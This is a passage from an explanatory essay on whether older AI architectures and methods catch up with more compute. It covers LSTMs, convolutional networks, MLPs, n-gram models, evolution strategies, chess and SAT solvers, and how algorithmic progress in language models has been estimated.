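
| Architecture | How it differs from the standard transformer | Slope for loss | Slope for language tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | No change | 0.54 | 0.28 |
| GLU-Transformer | A different layer between the attention steps | 0.49 | 0.24 |
| Evolved Transformer | Found by automated search; mixes in convolution | 0.44 | 0.22 |
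| Lightweight convolution | Small filters over neighbouring tokens replace attention | 0.32 | 0.13 |
| MLP-Mixer | A fixed learned mixture of positions replaces attention to the input | 0.32 | −0.03 |
| Performer | A cheaper approximation of attention | 0.25 | 0.05 |

The standard transformer's loss fell fastest with scale, although it wasn't the best model at every size. On SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, the smallest Evolved Transformer scored 57.1, against 56.9 for the smallest standard one. At the next size up, the Evolved Transformer led by 66.2 to 65.3. The standard transformer then overtook it, and led by 81.5 to 78.3 at the largest size. Hestness and colleagues had suggested that researchers could explore architectures on small datasets, because different models would improve in proportion. Following that advice here would have led researchers to pick the network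 that did worse at the largest size.

Tay and colleagues gave all the architectures the same training recipe, which other researchers had developed for a transformer. That makes the comparison simple but not entirely fair. Each slope also comes from only a handful of model sizes. A specialist in convolutional language models might have narrowed the gap with better settings. Settings are less likely to explain the whole gap, because several alternatives matched the transformer when they were small.

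The data also affect the exponent. Barkeshli and colleagues trained transformers on progressively simpler artificial text, ending with text in which each token depends only on the one before. The exponents changed steadily as the text got simpler. A gap between architectures measured on web text could therefore be larger or smaller for computer code or video.

### The same loss can hide different abilities

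All the compute-equivalent gains for text above treat two models as equal if they have the same loss. Tay and colleagues also fine-tuned their models (trained them further) on language tasks, and their results show that this assumption can fail badly when the architectures differ.

| Model | Loss | Compute per pass (first row = 1) | GLUE score | SuperGLUE score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, base size | 1.75 | 1 | 83.8 | 74.0 |
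| Lightweight convolution, largest size | 1.75 | 6.8 | 73.3 | 64.1 |
| Transformer, large size | 1.61 | 3.0 | 86.4 | 78.3 |
| MLP-Mixer, largest size | 1.61 | 4.2 | 57.3 | 58.9 |

The convolutional model needed nearly seven times as much compute per pass to match the smaller transformer's loss, and it still scored about ten points lower on both GLUE and SuperGLUE, which test language understanding. The MLP-Mixer did worse. As it grew, its loss fell steadily from 2.15 to 1.61, but its GLUE score also fell, from 65.4 to 57.3.

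Tay and colleagues think the reason is that many of these tasks require the network to compare two pieces of text, such as a question and a passage. This is easy with attention but not with a filter that covers only neighbouring words. The weakness barely affects the average loss, because most words can be predicted from the words next to them.

This further complicates the interchangeability claim, because if the same is true of LSTMs, the 29-fold gap would understate the compute they need to match a transformer's abilities. The finding also makes the sufficiency claim harder to test, since a method could keep getting better at prediction after it stopped getting better at something important. However, the experiment tested fairly small models after fine-tuning, and it doesn't rule out that much larger models could learn to make these comparisons in some other way.

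### Convolutional networks kept up in vision

The best evidence that neural network architectures are interchangeable comes from image recognition. Convolutional networks dominated the field for almost a decade, until vision transformers began to replace them around 2020. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and treats them like the tokens of a text. Many researchers came to believe that convolutional networks worked well with modest datasets but couldn't compete with transformers on web-scale ones.

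Smith, Brock and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this belief in *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (2023). They trained the NFNet, a purely convolutional design from 2021, on about 4 billion labelled images, changing only simple settings such as the step size and the length of training. They used budgets from 400 to 110,000 core-hours on Google's TPU-v4 chips, and the loss followed a power law as compute increased. They then fine-tuned the network on ImageNet, the standard test of image recognition, and compared it with published results for vision transformers.

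| Network | Architecture | Pretraining on TPU-v4 (core-hours, estimated) | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFNet-F7+ | Convolutional | 110,000 | 90.3% |
| ViT-g/14 | Transformer | 120,000 | 90.2% |
| SoViT-400m/14 | Transformer | 130,000 | 90.3% |
| ViT-G/14 | Transformer | 280,000 | 90.45% |

With a further change to the fine-tuning, the NFNet reached 90.4%. Its best reported result without the extra images was 86.8%, so the extra data and compute mattered much more than the choice between convolution and attention. Smith and colleagues wrote that their work "reinforces the bitter lesson" and that data and compute are the most important factors for any sensibly designed model.

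The comparison has some weaknesses. The transformers were trained on an earlier version of the dataset, with about 3 billion images, and other teams had chosen their settings. The NFNet was optimised for the TPU-v4 and performs worse on other chips, so part of its efficiency is the hardware luck that Hooker describes. All four networks also score within a quarter of a percentage point of each other on ImageNet, which gives each picture one label even if it contains several objects. This could make a real difference between the networks hard to see near the top of the scale.

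Other studies suggest that convolutional networks and vision transformers perform similarly but not identically. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) describes a purely convolutional network that competes with the leading vision transformers on several tests. Researchers had studied many of its components separately over the previous decade but hadn't combined them, which suggests that transformers seemed further ahead partly because they were compared with outdated convolutional networks. *CoAtNet* (2021) combined convolution with attention and did better than either alone. It reached 90.88% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 90.45% for ViT-G/14, and used less compute. In another comparison, it almost matched an NFNet in half the training time.

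A factor of about two would equal several months of growth in compute, which is small enough to fit the interchangeability claim. Older networks likely keep up better on images than on language because an image has a fixed size. After enough layers, a convolutional network has combined information from the whole picture and doesn't need to retain information from ten thousand steps earlier. Convolution performs comparably when its built-in assumption, that nearby pixels belong together, does little harm. In Tay and colleagues' experiments, similar filters over words did much worse.

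### The simplest network of all

The multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, which dates from 1958, has no such assumption. It receives an image as one long list of numbers, and every unit in the first layer connects to every pixel. An MLP would learn just as well if someone shuffled the pixels of every image in the same way. It has to learn from examples that neighbouring pixels are related.

Bachmann, Anagnostidis and Hofmann (2023), in *Scaling MLPs*, trained MLPs with modern methods, running every experiment on a single GPU. On CIFAR-10, a test with ten categories of small images, an MLP trained only on CIFAR-10's training images got 75.4% right, while a ResNet18, a standard small convolutional network, got 93.2%. A larger MLP first pretrained on 12 million other images got 94.2%, and 95.5% when it averaged its answers over 100 crops of each image.

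ImageNet was much harder for the pretrained MLP, which reached 43.3% accuracy, or 51.5% with the 100 crops, compared with 69.7% for a ResNet18 without pretraining. The ResNet had the advantage of full-size images, while the MLP was given 64 by 64 pixel versions. But the large benefit from cropping suggests that the MLP also had trouble with objects that weren't in the middle.

The MLP's errors followed a power law as compute grew, which supports sufficiency, at least over the range tested. But the MLP's data needs grew faster than a transformer's. For transformers, the usual advice is to increase network size and the amount of data in equal proportion. For MLPs, Bachmann and colleagues found that the best amount of data grew as the 0.65th power of compute, and the best network size as only the 0.35th. With a million times more compute, a transformer would need 1,000 times more data, and an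 MLP about 8,000 times more. Training an architecture like this could therefore exhaust the available data while plenty of compute remained.

Bachmann and colleagues also supplied some knowledge about images through the training data. They randomly flipped, cropped and blended the pictures during pretraining, which raised one MLP's later accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 69.9% to 91.5%. Flipped pictures, for example, teach the network that a cat is still a cat when its image is reversed. Convolution builds some knowledge of this kind into the architecture instead. The MLP result is therefore stronger evidence that a network can do without built-in knowledge of images than that the whole training process can.

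### Rebuilding the recurrent network

Work on recurrent networks has revived, and recent results are much better for them than the 2017 design would suggest. In *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) compared transformers with the xLSTM, a redesigned LSTM. They report that the xLSTM consistently reached a lower loss for the same compute. Their models had 80 million to 7 billion parameters and trained on 2 billion to 2 trillion tokens. The largest was more than 300 times the size of the largest LSTM in Gundlach and colleagues' experiment.

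If that holds up, recurrence isn't what limits the old LSTM. The xLSTM also reads text in time proportional to its length, whereas standard attention takes time proportional to the square of the length. In 2022, Tay and colleagues found that going from the base to the large size improved the result of the Performer, another linear-time method, by only 2.7%, compared with 8.4% for the standard transformer. The xLSTM results suggest that the Performer scaled poorly because of its particular design rather than because it runs in linear time.

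These results warrant some caution because Beck and colleagues, who include LSTM co-inventor Sepp Hochreiter, developed the network they were testing. They probably knew more about tuning it than about tuning its rival, the reverse of the problem in the earlier experiments. Their main comparison also uses loss, which doesn't directly measure how well the xLSTM retrieves a detail from a long text, the task where a fixed memory should struggle most.

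The original LSTM needs its output for one token before it can compute the gates for the next, so a chip can't process a training text in parallel. The main block of the xLSTM, a redesign of the LSTM, removes this dependence. It also has a much larger memory, though still of fixed size, because it stores a matrix instead of a single row of numbers. With 512 units, for example, a row holds 512 numbers and a square matrix holds about 262,000.

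State-space models such as Mamba, from 2023, also have a fixed-size memory and can be trained in parallel. Some developers combine such layers with attention. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, from 2025, uses a recurrent-style memory in three out of every four layers and attention in the fourth. This keeps most of the savings on long texts and still lets the network look up exact details. Because hybrids still use attention, their success isn't evidence that recurrence would be enough by itself.

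If a recurrent design and a transformer perform about equally well with billions of parameters, there are at least two capable architectures for researchers to find. But the two discoveries aren't independent, because the people who rebuilt the LSTM already knew what the transformer did well, had its training recipes, and could compare their results against it. Without the transformer, they might have taken much longer.

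The other experiments also involve networks that are only partly old:

| Older design | What the experimenters changed or added |
|---|---|
| LSTM for text (Gundlach and colleagues) | A modern optimiser and step-size schedule, no dropout, web text |
| LSTM for speech (Droppo and Elibol) | Layer normalisation and residual connections |
| Convolutional network (Smith and colleagues) | A 2021 design that limits the size of training steps to keep them stable, billions of images |
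| MLP (Bachmann and colleagues) | Layer normalisation, residual connections, a 2023 optimiser, altered copies of images |

Residual connections let a layer's input skip past the layer and, like normalisation, help keep a deep network stable. Bachmann and colleagues found that even their plainest MLP needed normalisation to train reliably at every size. None of these experiments shows that a complete recipe from 1997 would have worked if someone had simply run it on more chips.

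The results fit Amodei's list fairly well. Smith and colleagues set similar conditions for a "sensibly designed" model, which must be expressive enough and have training signals that stay stable. The LSTM for speech met these conditions and still had the lower exponent. For long sequences, then, the list seems to be missing a good way to access information from far back in the input.

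## Do older methods outside deep learning also catch up with more computing power?

All the older networks in those experiments learned by gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small adjustments to the parameters to lower the loss. Methods that work in some other way are a harder test of whether resources can make up for a weaker algorithm. People have run several of these methods with far more data or compute than their inventors had, and some improved enormously while others barely improved at all.

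### Counting words

An n-gram model predicts the next word by counting. Suppose a collection of text contains "a cup of" 1,000 times, and the next word is "tea" in 300 of those cases. The model then gives "tea" a probability of 30%. In general,

P(next token | context) = count(context followed by that token) / count(context)

The example is a 4-gram model, which counts sequences of four words. Its training consists only of this counting, so it can take in huge amounts of text with little computing power.

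Most sequences never appear, however much text there is. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, there are about 2.4×10^22 possible sequences of five tokens. A collection of five trillion tokens contains at most one in five billion of them. Most of the missing sequences are gibberish, but many are good English, and the formula gives them a probability of zero. A common remedy is backoff. If a word never follows the full context, the model drops the earliest word of the context and looks up the shorter sequence.

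*Large Language Models in Machine Translation* (Brants, Popat and colleagues, 2007) describes how Google trained n-gram models on up to 2 trillion tokens, producing models with up to 300 billion n-grams. The team used a very crude method of handling rare sequences, which they named Stupid Backoff. They found that with more training data it came close to the quality of Kneser-Ney smoothing, a more careful method. This supports the claim that algorithms are interchangeable, but only for two methods that both rely on counting. Hestness and colleagues' comparison was similarly narrow, because it covered only recurrent networks.

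In 2007, Google already had 2 trillion tokens of text, more than a third of what Olmo 3 used in its initial training phase 18 years later. But counting word sequences in that text didn't produce anything like a modern language model.

In *Infini-gram*, Liu, Min and colleagues (2024) indexed 5 trillion tokens and removed the limit on context length. A table of every 5-gram in 1.4 trillion tokens would fill 28 terabytes, and longer sequences would need far more, so they instead sorted every position in the text by the words that follow it. This puts all occurrences of a phrase next to each other, so a program can count them in a fraction of a second. To predict the next word, the program finds the longest ending of the prompt that occurs in the collection and looks at what came next. Indexing 1.4 trillion tokens took about two days on one machine without GPUs.

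In a test with 360 billion tokens of reference text, an ordinary 5-gram model correctly predicted 29% of the tokens in human-written documents. The unlimited version, which can match passages of any length, predicted 47%. Its accuracy rose above 75% when the matching passage was at least 15 tokens long, but half the time the longest match was no more than six tokens. It was good at finishing long words, stock phrases and names that had already begun, but poor at predicting the first token of a name, which usually requires knowing a fact.

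Liu and colleagues also averaged the model's probabilities with those of neural networks. They measured the result by perplexity, which is e raised to the loss and is roughly the number of equally likely options for the next token.

| Neural network | Perplexity alone | Perplexity with counting added |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 7 billion parameters | 5.83 | 4.66 |
| Llama-2, 13 billion parameters | 5.43 | 4.42 |
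| Llama-2, 70 billion parameters | 4.65 | 3.95 |

All these figures come from the same test set, and the counting model had 1.8 trillion tokens of text to search.

With counting added, the 13-billion-parameter network beat the 70-billion-parameter one without it, so by this measure a searchable collection of text made up for a fivefold difference in size. Counting helped larger networks less, closing 24% of the gap to perfect prediction for the smallest Llama-2 and 19% for the largest.

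Although the combination predicted text better, Liu and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that it might not help with writing open-ended text and could even harm it, because the counting model sometimes predicted completely irrelevant tokens and the text then went off topic. As with the MLP-Mixer, the better average score didn't reflect a serious weakness.

Counting fails on new sequences because it treats each sequence separately. A thousand examples of "the vet examined the cat" don't help an n-gram model predict "the vet examined the ferret". A neural network represents words as lists of numbers. Training makes these lists similar for words that people use in similar ways, so learning from sentences about cats also changes the network's predictions about ferrets.

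Given limitless text, an n-gram model with no limit on context length would eventually predict as well as any model can. Enough data is therefore sufficient in principle, but the amount needed is impractical because each extra token of context multiplies the number of possible sequences by 30,000, the size of the vocabulary. A bigger neural network can use extra compute to learn more from the same text, but an n-gram model only counts sequences, so extra compute doesn't improve it once the counting is done.

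### Learning from random changes

Evolution strategies train a network without working out how each parameter affects the result. The program makes a number of copies of the network and adds a small random amount to every parameter in each copy. It runs the copies on a task and scores them. Then it moves the original network towards the copies that scored well and away from those that scored badly:

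new parameters = old parameters + α · (1/n) · Σ Fᵢεᵢ

Here n is the number of copies, εᵢ is the list of random changes in copy i, Fᵢ is that copy's score relative to the average, and α is the step size.

The method is simple, but each copy tests only one direction out of a vast number. In a network with a billion parameters, a random change is almost at right angles to the most useful one, with the cosine of the angle between them typically about 0.00003. Backpropagation finds the effect of every parameter with about as much computation as running the network three times. In the worst case, random trials need about as many runs as there are parameters to get comparable information, so their disadvantage grows with the size of the network.

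*Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (2017) proposed evolution strategies for training by reward, but most researchers still believed the method couldn't work on large language models. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) report the first successful use of it to fine-tune all the weights of billion-parameter language models. They call it a viable alternative to reinforcement learning.

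This is evidence that learning algorithms are interchangeable in the last stage of training, where gradient descent has the smallest advantage. In reinforcement learning, a model often writes a whole answer and receives a single score, so gradient methods, like gradient-free ones, have to infer from noisy trials which choices helped. In pretraining, every token provides its own error signal, so a method that ignores these individual signals loses much more information.

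Qiu and colleagues also started from models that had already learned language through gradient descent. Such a model can do many tasks some of the time, so a random change may make it slightly better or worse. Almost any change to an untrained network produces another network that writes gibberish, which leaves no better version to select. The experiment therefore doesn't show that evolution strategies could train a language model from scratch.

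### Old software on new computers

Chess programs and puzzle solvers allow a more direct comparison, because people can run an old program on a new computer and a new program on an old one.

*A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, 2020) compares old and new solvers for Boolean satisfiability (SAT) on old and new computers. A SAT problem is a logical formula with many variables, each true or false. The solver has to find values that make the whole formula true, or prove that none exist. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider gave three solvers from 1996–2003 and three from 2016–2019 the same 200 problems, with 15 minutes for each, on both a 1999 desktop computer and a 2019 server.

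| Problems solved out of 200 | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Old solvers, average | 53 | 80 |
| New solvers, average | 94 | 191 |
| Old solvers, solved by at least one | 87 | 124 |
| New solvers, solved by at least one | 124 | 198 |

On average, new solvers running on two-decade-old hardware solved 94 problems, while two-decade-old solvers running on new hardware solved 80. The two groups tied on the number of problems solved by at least one member.

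The new computer raised the average number of problems solved by 97 for the new solvers, but by only 27 for the old ones. The total gain of 138 can't be divided cleanly between hardware and software, because hardware accounts for 27 of it if you upgrade the computer first but 97 if you upgrade the software first.

The old solvers also differed greatly in how much they gained from the new computer. Siege, from 2003, went from solving 37 problems to 93. Grasp, from 1996, went from 73 to 76, and Satz, an older type of solver, went from 7 to 9. The difficulty of SAT problems can explain such small gains. If each extra variable doubles the work, a computer that is ten times faster can handle only about three more variables. But Fichte and colleagues also limited every solver to 512 megabytes of memory on both machines, and old code may have other limits, so Grasp's algorithm may not be why it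 improved so little.

The test favoured the new solvers because researchers had widely used its problems to tune solvers, and because modern solvers suit modern chips. The winner of a 2019 competition solved only 77 problems on the old computer, 29 fewer than the 2016 solver. The hardware improvement was also small by the standards of AI. The clock speed rose about sixfold, though the newer chip also does more in each cycle, and the solvers didn't run in parallel. The test didn't measure how Grasp would perform with a million times more compute.

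### Chess

Chess players and programs have Elo ratings, which predict results from the difference between two ratings. A player who is 200 points ahead should score about 76%.

Hippke (2020), in *Measuring hardware overhang*, estimated how slow a computer could be and still play chess at world-champion level with modern software. IBM's Deep Blue needed 480 special chess chips to beat Kasparov in 1997. Hippke limited how many positions Stockfish 8, a leading program released in 2016, could examine, to match the speeds of old computers. Stockfish reached Kasparov's rating of 2850 at the speed of an ordinary desktop chip from 1994. The better software had the same effect as 100 to 1,000 times more compute, but the gain was smaller on very slow machines.

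Neural chess programs performed worse than classical ones on slow processors. At the speed of a 200 MHz Pentium, Leela Chess Zero reached a rating of about 3000, and Stockfish matched it with half the compute. On modern hardware, neural programs can beat classical ones. The improvement from neural networks therefore seems to depend on the amount of compute, although the type of chip also matters, since neural networks run much better on GPUs.

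*How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* proposed testing old software on new hardware and new software on old hardware. Hippke tried this in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021). Rebel 6, whose family of programs was among the strongest in the 1990s, lost all 1,000 of its games against Stockfish, so he couldn't measure the gap. He then compared Stockfish 3, from 2013, with Stockfish 13, from 2021, and found that the older version needed about 32 times as much compute to play equally well.

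Over those eight years, chips in the same price range became about eight times faster. At that pace, a 32-fold improvement takes 13 years, so the 2013 software would have reached the 2021 standard of play about 13 years late. If compute had grown 4.1-fold each year, as it has for notable AI models, the delay would have been two and a half years.

The eightfold speed-up raised Stockfish 3's rating by 189 Elo points. The gap between the two versions was 379 points on a list that compares many programs and 631 in Stockfish's own tests, so Hippke attributes 30–50% of the progress to compute. But those gaps seem to compare the versions at equal speed. If so, the hardware gain should be added to them, which lowers compute's share of the total to about 23–33%. All the games were very fast, with 30 seconds or less of thinking time. Stockfish also added a small neural network in version 12, so some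 of the software gain came from deep learning.

### How large is compute's share over decades?

Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, reviewed longer records for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and found that gains from algorithms were roughly 50–100% as large as gains from hardware. Chess programs had improved by about 50 Elo points a year over four decades, and hardware accounted for about half of that, though the estimates were noisy. Hardware also accounted for about half of the progress in Go and in a selection of physics simulations. Most algorithms improved through many small steps, so progress was fairly smooth from year to year.

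Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, attribute more of the performance gains to compute. For each field, they fitted a straight line to performance against the logarithm of compute.

| Field | Gain from ten times more compute | Variation that compute explains | Data points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo points | 88% | 31 |
| Go | 246 Elo points | 49% | 104 |
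| Temperature forecasts, three days ahead | 0.33°F less error | 94% | 22 |
| Protein structure | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% | 5 |

In every field, steady improvement takes exponentially more compute. If a chess player has ten possible moves each turn, looking four moves ahead means examining 10,000 positions, and looking six ahead means examining a million. Halving the grid spacing of a weather model in all three dimensions takes eight times as much computation. On the fitted line, cutting the forecast error by one more degree would take about a thousand times more compute.

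The percentages don't measure how much of the progress compute caused. Newer programs ran on newer computers, so if both improve steadily, a line fitted to compute also includes the effect of better software. Thompson and colleagues acknowledge that compute's share implicitly includes the algorithm changes needed to use that compute. Their five protein systems include AlphaFold 1 and AlphaFold 2, which differ in much more than compute.

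In chess, the contributions of compute and software can be roughly separated. Deep Blue's designers estimated that a tenfold increase in speed added about 200 rating points. According to Thompson and colleagues, the compute that chess programs used grew 38% a year, which would add about 28 points a year at that rate. Programs actually gained 37.6 points a year between 1957 and 2019, so compute supplied about three-quarters of the gain. Its share was much smaller between 2013 and 2021, probably because software improved unusually quickly in those years. The 2013–2021 comparison also held the price of the chips roughly constant, while the builders of machines like Deep Blue spent more and more.

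### Why general AI is different

Chess and SAT provide useful evidence about how much compute a better method saves, but only the compute a program uses to solve a problem, not the compute for training it. They don't help answer whether enough compute makes any general method sufficient, because programmers already know that exhaustive search would solve both given enough compute. For example, a program can try every combination of values in a SAT problem, but with 300 variables there are about 2×10^90 combinations.

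A classical chess program or SAT solver gets everything it needs from the rules, so a faster computer always lets it search more without more data. An n-gram model, by contrast, depends entirely on data. A system that can do most intellectual work needs to learn facts about the world that no set of rules contains, and on many tasks it can't check its answer the way a SAT solver can.

Fields with clear scores may also be unrepresentative. Grace warns that well-defined measures tend to overstate the progress people care about, and that people may study a field because it has improved quickly. The US president's science advisers wrote in 2010 that gains from algorithms had "vastly exceeded" those from faster processors, a claim that *Measuring the Pace of Innovation* describes as bold.

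Her review also shows how quickly such evidence can become outdated. In 2013 she found steeply diminishing gains in accuracy across various forms of machine learning, with faster recent progress only on some vision tasks. By 2017, AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, had noted that machine learning was progressing faster than before. Extrapolating from her six fields would have given the worst forecast for machine learning, the field closest to general AI.

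## How much of past progress came from algorithms, and how much from data?

Grace's review came too early to cover most of deep learning, but researchers have since measured progress in machine learning itself. Most of them estimate how much AI systems have improved, subtract the part that extra compute explains, and credit algorithms with the rest. If a model improves as much as it would have with 100 times more compute, but its developers used only 20 times more, algorithms get credit for the remaining factor of five. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to how economists measure productivity, as the growth that extra workers and machines don't explain.

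When researchers calculate "algorithmic progress" as a remainder, the figure includes everything they didn't measure, such as better data, along with any errors in their estimates of compute. A large figure may therefore be weak evidence of how much learning algorithms themselves improved.

### Matching AlexNet with less compute

The simplest way to measure algorithmic progress, which needs no statistics, is to count how much compute later networks need to match an earlier one. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, did this for AlexNet, the convolutional network whose ImageNet results in 2012 started the boom in deep learning. They mostly retrained later networks from open code and counted the operations until each one had the right label among its five best guesses 79.1% of the time, as AlexNet did.

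By 2019 the best network, EfficientNet-b0, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, which means efficiency doubled every 16 months. Over the same period, Moore's law would have made the calculations about 11 times cheaper.

All the networks learned from the same images, so a better dataset can't explain the gain. EfficientNet-b0 needed 22 times fewer passes through the images and half as many operations per pass. Hernandez and Brown credit several changes, including batch normalisation, residual connections, sparser connections between units, and network sizes better suited to the task.

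Small decisions can change the measured gain a lot. AlexNet reached 78.8% accuracy after 62 of its 90 training passes, and if training had ended there, the gain would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold. Smoothing the schedule of step sizes for the newer networks often made them look two to four times more efficient, without meaningfully changing their final accuracy.

The measured rate of progress can also depend on the target accuracy. Hernandez and Brown found a similar rate at one higher target, but in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), Erdil and Besiroglu report that the rate varied much more. The compute required halved every 7.7 months for a target of 60% accuracy on the first guess, and every three weeks for a target of 88%.

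The method also leaves out the invention that first makes a level of performance possible. Nobody had reached AlexNet's accuracy before AlexNet, so the method uses AlexNet as the starting point and doesn't count the progress AlexNet itself made. Hernandez and Brown argue that such first steps might be worth a factor of 100 or more, and that the factor of 44 could badly understate progress in image recognition.

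### Fitting one formula to ten years of language models

Language models are harder to compare this way, because their developers use different texts and rarely retrain old models. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, instead collected results for about 230 models from 2012 to 2023, on three standard tests of text prediction. They fitted one formula to all of them:

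L = A / (N·e^(g·t))^α + B / (D·e^(h·t))^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, and t the number of years since a reference date. The terms g and h are the yearly rates at which algorithmic progress makes parameters and tokens more effective, so a model from 2023 performs like a much larger one from 2014.

In the best fit by Ho and colleagues, the compute needed to reach a given loss halves every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. They extrapolate this to a 22,000-fold gain between 2014 and 2023, but call the extrapolation naive because no pair of models in their dataset shows a gain of even 10,000-fold. Gundlach and colleagues quote the 22,000-fold figure for 2012 to 2023.

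Compute grew about a million-fold over those years, so it still contributed more than algorithms did. To divide the credit, Ho and colleagues used Shapley values, which average each change's contribution over every order in which the changes could have happened. In the SAT experiment, for example, the new computer added 27 solved problems if it came before the new software and 97 if it came after, so its Shapley value is the average, 62, out of a total gain of 138. For language models, this method attributes 60–95% of the improvement to scaling and 5–40% to algorithms.

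When progress is divided between scaling and algorithms, more text counts as scaling and better text counts as an algorithmic improvement. Ho and colleagues attribute 57% of the progress between an early transformer from 2018 and GPT-3 to larger networks, 36% to larger datasets, and the remaining 7% to better algorithms and better text combined. They say their formula can't separate those last two.

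### How fast was it really?

Epoch AI later recalculated the uncertainty with updated data. The central estimate is still that the compute requirement falls threefold each year, but the 95% interval now runs from 1.5-fold to 64-fold, which excludes zero progress but leaves the rate very uncertain. Over nine years, those limits compound to gains of 38-fold and nearly 2×10^16-fold.

Other attempts have the same problem. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked directly for newer models that outperformed earlier ones with similar compute, and found rates of efficiency improvement that differed by a factor of 16. With so few models, a single pair can produce an implausible rate. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well, and used about a fifth of the compute, a pace that would improve efficiency 240 million-fold if it lasted a year.

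Ho and colleagues' formula also assumes that all laboratories have equally good algorithms in any given year. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, explains how this assumption can distort the result. If the laboratories with the best algorithms also use the most data, the fitted formula credits data with some of the improvement that came from better algorithms. It then overestimates the value of data and underestimates the rate of algorithmic progress. If laboratories with good algorithms instead use less data to save money, the formula overestimates the rate of algorithmic progress.

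In Whitfill's simulations, where true progress was set at 45% a year, the bias was large in both directions. The estimate was 16.5% when the correlation between the quality of a laboratory's algorithms and the size of its dataset was 0.5, and 93% when the correlation was −0.5.

He also found a hint that the real bias makes progress look too fast. In experiments that hold the algorithm fixed, the exponent β is about 0.37, but Ho and colleagues' fit gives 0.04. The estimated rate of progress comes from dividing by this exponent, so an exponent nine times too small makes progress look nine times too fast. The value of each token doubles about every nine months with the fitted exponent, but about every seven years with the experimental one.

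Whitfill describes the ninefold correction as very much a first pass, since the two exponents could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues think their exponent is lower because of the range of model sizes in their data. Still, the Epoch AI essay, whose author also worked on the original estimate, calls the criticism "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". The essay nevertheless concludes that efficiency improves severalfold each year, because different approaches are all consistent with rates that fast. But those approaches share many weaknesses, so their agreement isn't strong evidence.

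### Taking a transformer apart

To isolate the effect of the algorithm, Gundlach and colleagues trained a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

| Newer choice | Older choice | Compute saved by the newer one |
|---|---|---|
| Normalise before each main step of a layer | Normalise after it | 1.87× |
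| AdamW optimiser | SGD | 1.67× |
| Rotary encoding of word order | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU, a function applied inside each layer | GeLU | 1.17× |
| RMSNorm, a simpler form of normalisation | Layer normalisation | 1.09× |
| Newer schedules of step sizes | Older ones | Under 1.05× |

Each of these changes saved less than half of the compute, and together they saved less than their separate gains suggest. Gundlach and colleagues reverted four components at once to imitate the transformer of 2017. Multiplying the separate gains gives 3.55-fold, but they measured 1.33-fold. That measurement is rough, because comparing individual training runs instead of the fitted curves gives 2.7-fold. For the whole path from the LSTM to the modern transformer, they measured a 7.9-fold gain, whereas multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7-fold.

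Their explanation is that how much a component helps depends on the components used with it. If you put the engine of a Model T into a modern car, it might run worse than it did in a Model T, so testing it there would exaggerate how much engines have improved. Similarly, the AdamW optimiser helps transformers, but the best LSTMs mostly used other optimisers. Multiplying together the gains from each published improvement will therefore tend to overstate total progress.

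Gundlach and colleagues didn't test better datasets, better tokenisers or mixtures of experts. Adding estimates for these from other papers brings the total to about 76-fold at this scale, which is still nearly 300 times smaller than 22,000-fold.

### Two changes account for most of the gain

The small experiment misses improvements that grow with compute. When Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated their fitted curves to 1.3×10^22 FLOP, the compute of a typical notable model in 2023, the curves accounted for most of the missing progress.

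| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of the total on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to a transformer of the 2017 type | 352× | 72% |
| Better division of compute between network size and data | 3.7× | 16% |
| Everything else they included | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | About 3,360× | 100% |

In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended that developers spend most of any extra compute on a larger network. With ten times as much compute, a developer would use 5.4 times as many parameters but only 1.9 times as much text. DeepMind's "Chinchilla" study corrected this in 2022, finding that parameters and text should grow about equally, by a factor of roughly 3.2 each. Later work traced the error to small test networks, a parameter count that left some parameters out, and a warm-up period that was the same length in every run.

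According to the formula Gundlach and colleagues derive, this correction makes almost no difference at 10^19 FLOP, but it reduces the compute needed by a factor of about 1.8 at 10^21 and about 7 at 10^23. Byrnes suggests in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that the mistake lasted so long because it wasted little compute until runs became huge, and because finding it meant paying for many big runs.

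The formula overstates the largest gains because it assumes that developers followed the old advice exactly. Google's PaLM, for example, had 540 billion parameters and about 1.44 training tokens per parameter. For the same compute, the old advice would have meant about 2.3 trillion parameters and only 180 billion tokens, and the formula gives a 26-fold gain from correcting that. But Google had already used more than four times that much text. With PaLM's actual numbers, the same scaling law gives about a fourfold gain, which matches Ho and colleagues' estimate for models of that size.

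The 352-fold gain from the transformer is even less certain, because it is extrapolated from runs of at most about 10^18 FLOP. If the curves stay fixed at 10^16 FLOP, where there are measurements, but the gap between the two architectures' scaling exponents is 25% smaller or larger than measured, total progress could be anywhere from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer's gain is only 7.2-fold, with an interval of 3.3 to 45.7, but in their formula the transformer can only reduce the loss by the same percentage at every scale.

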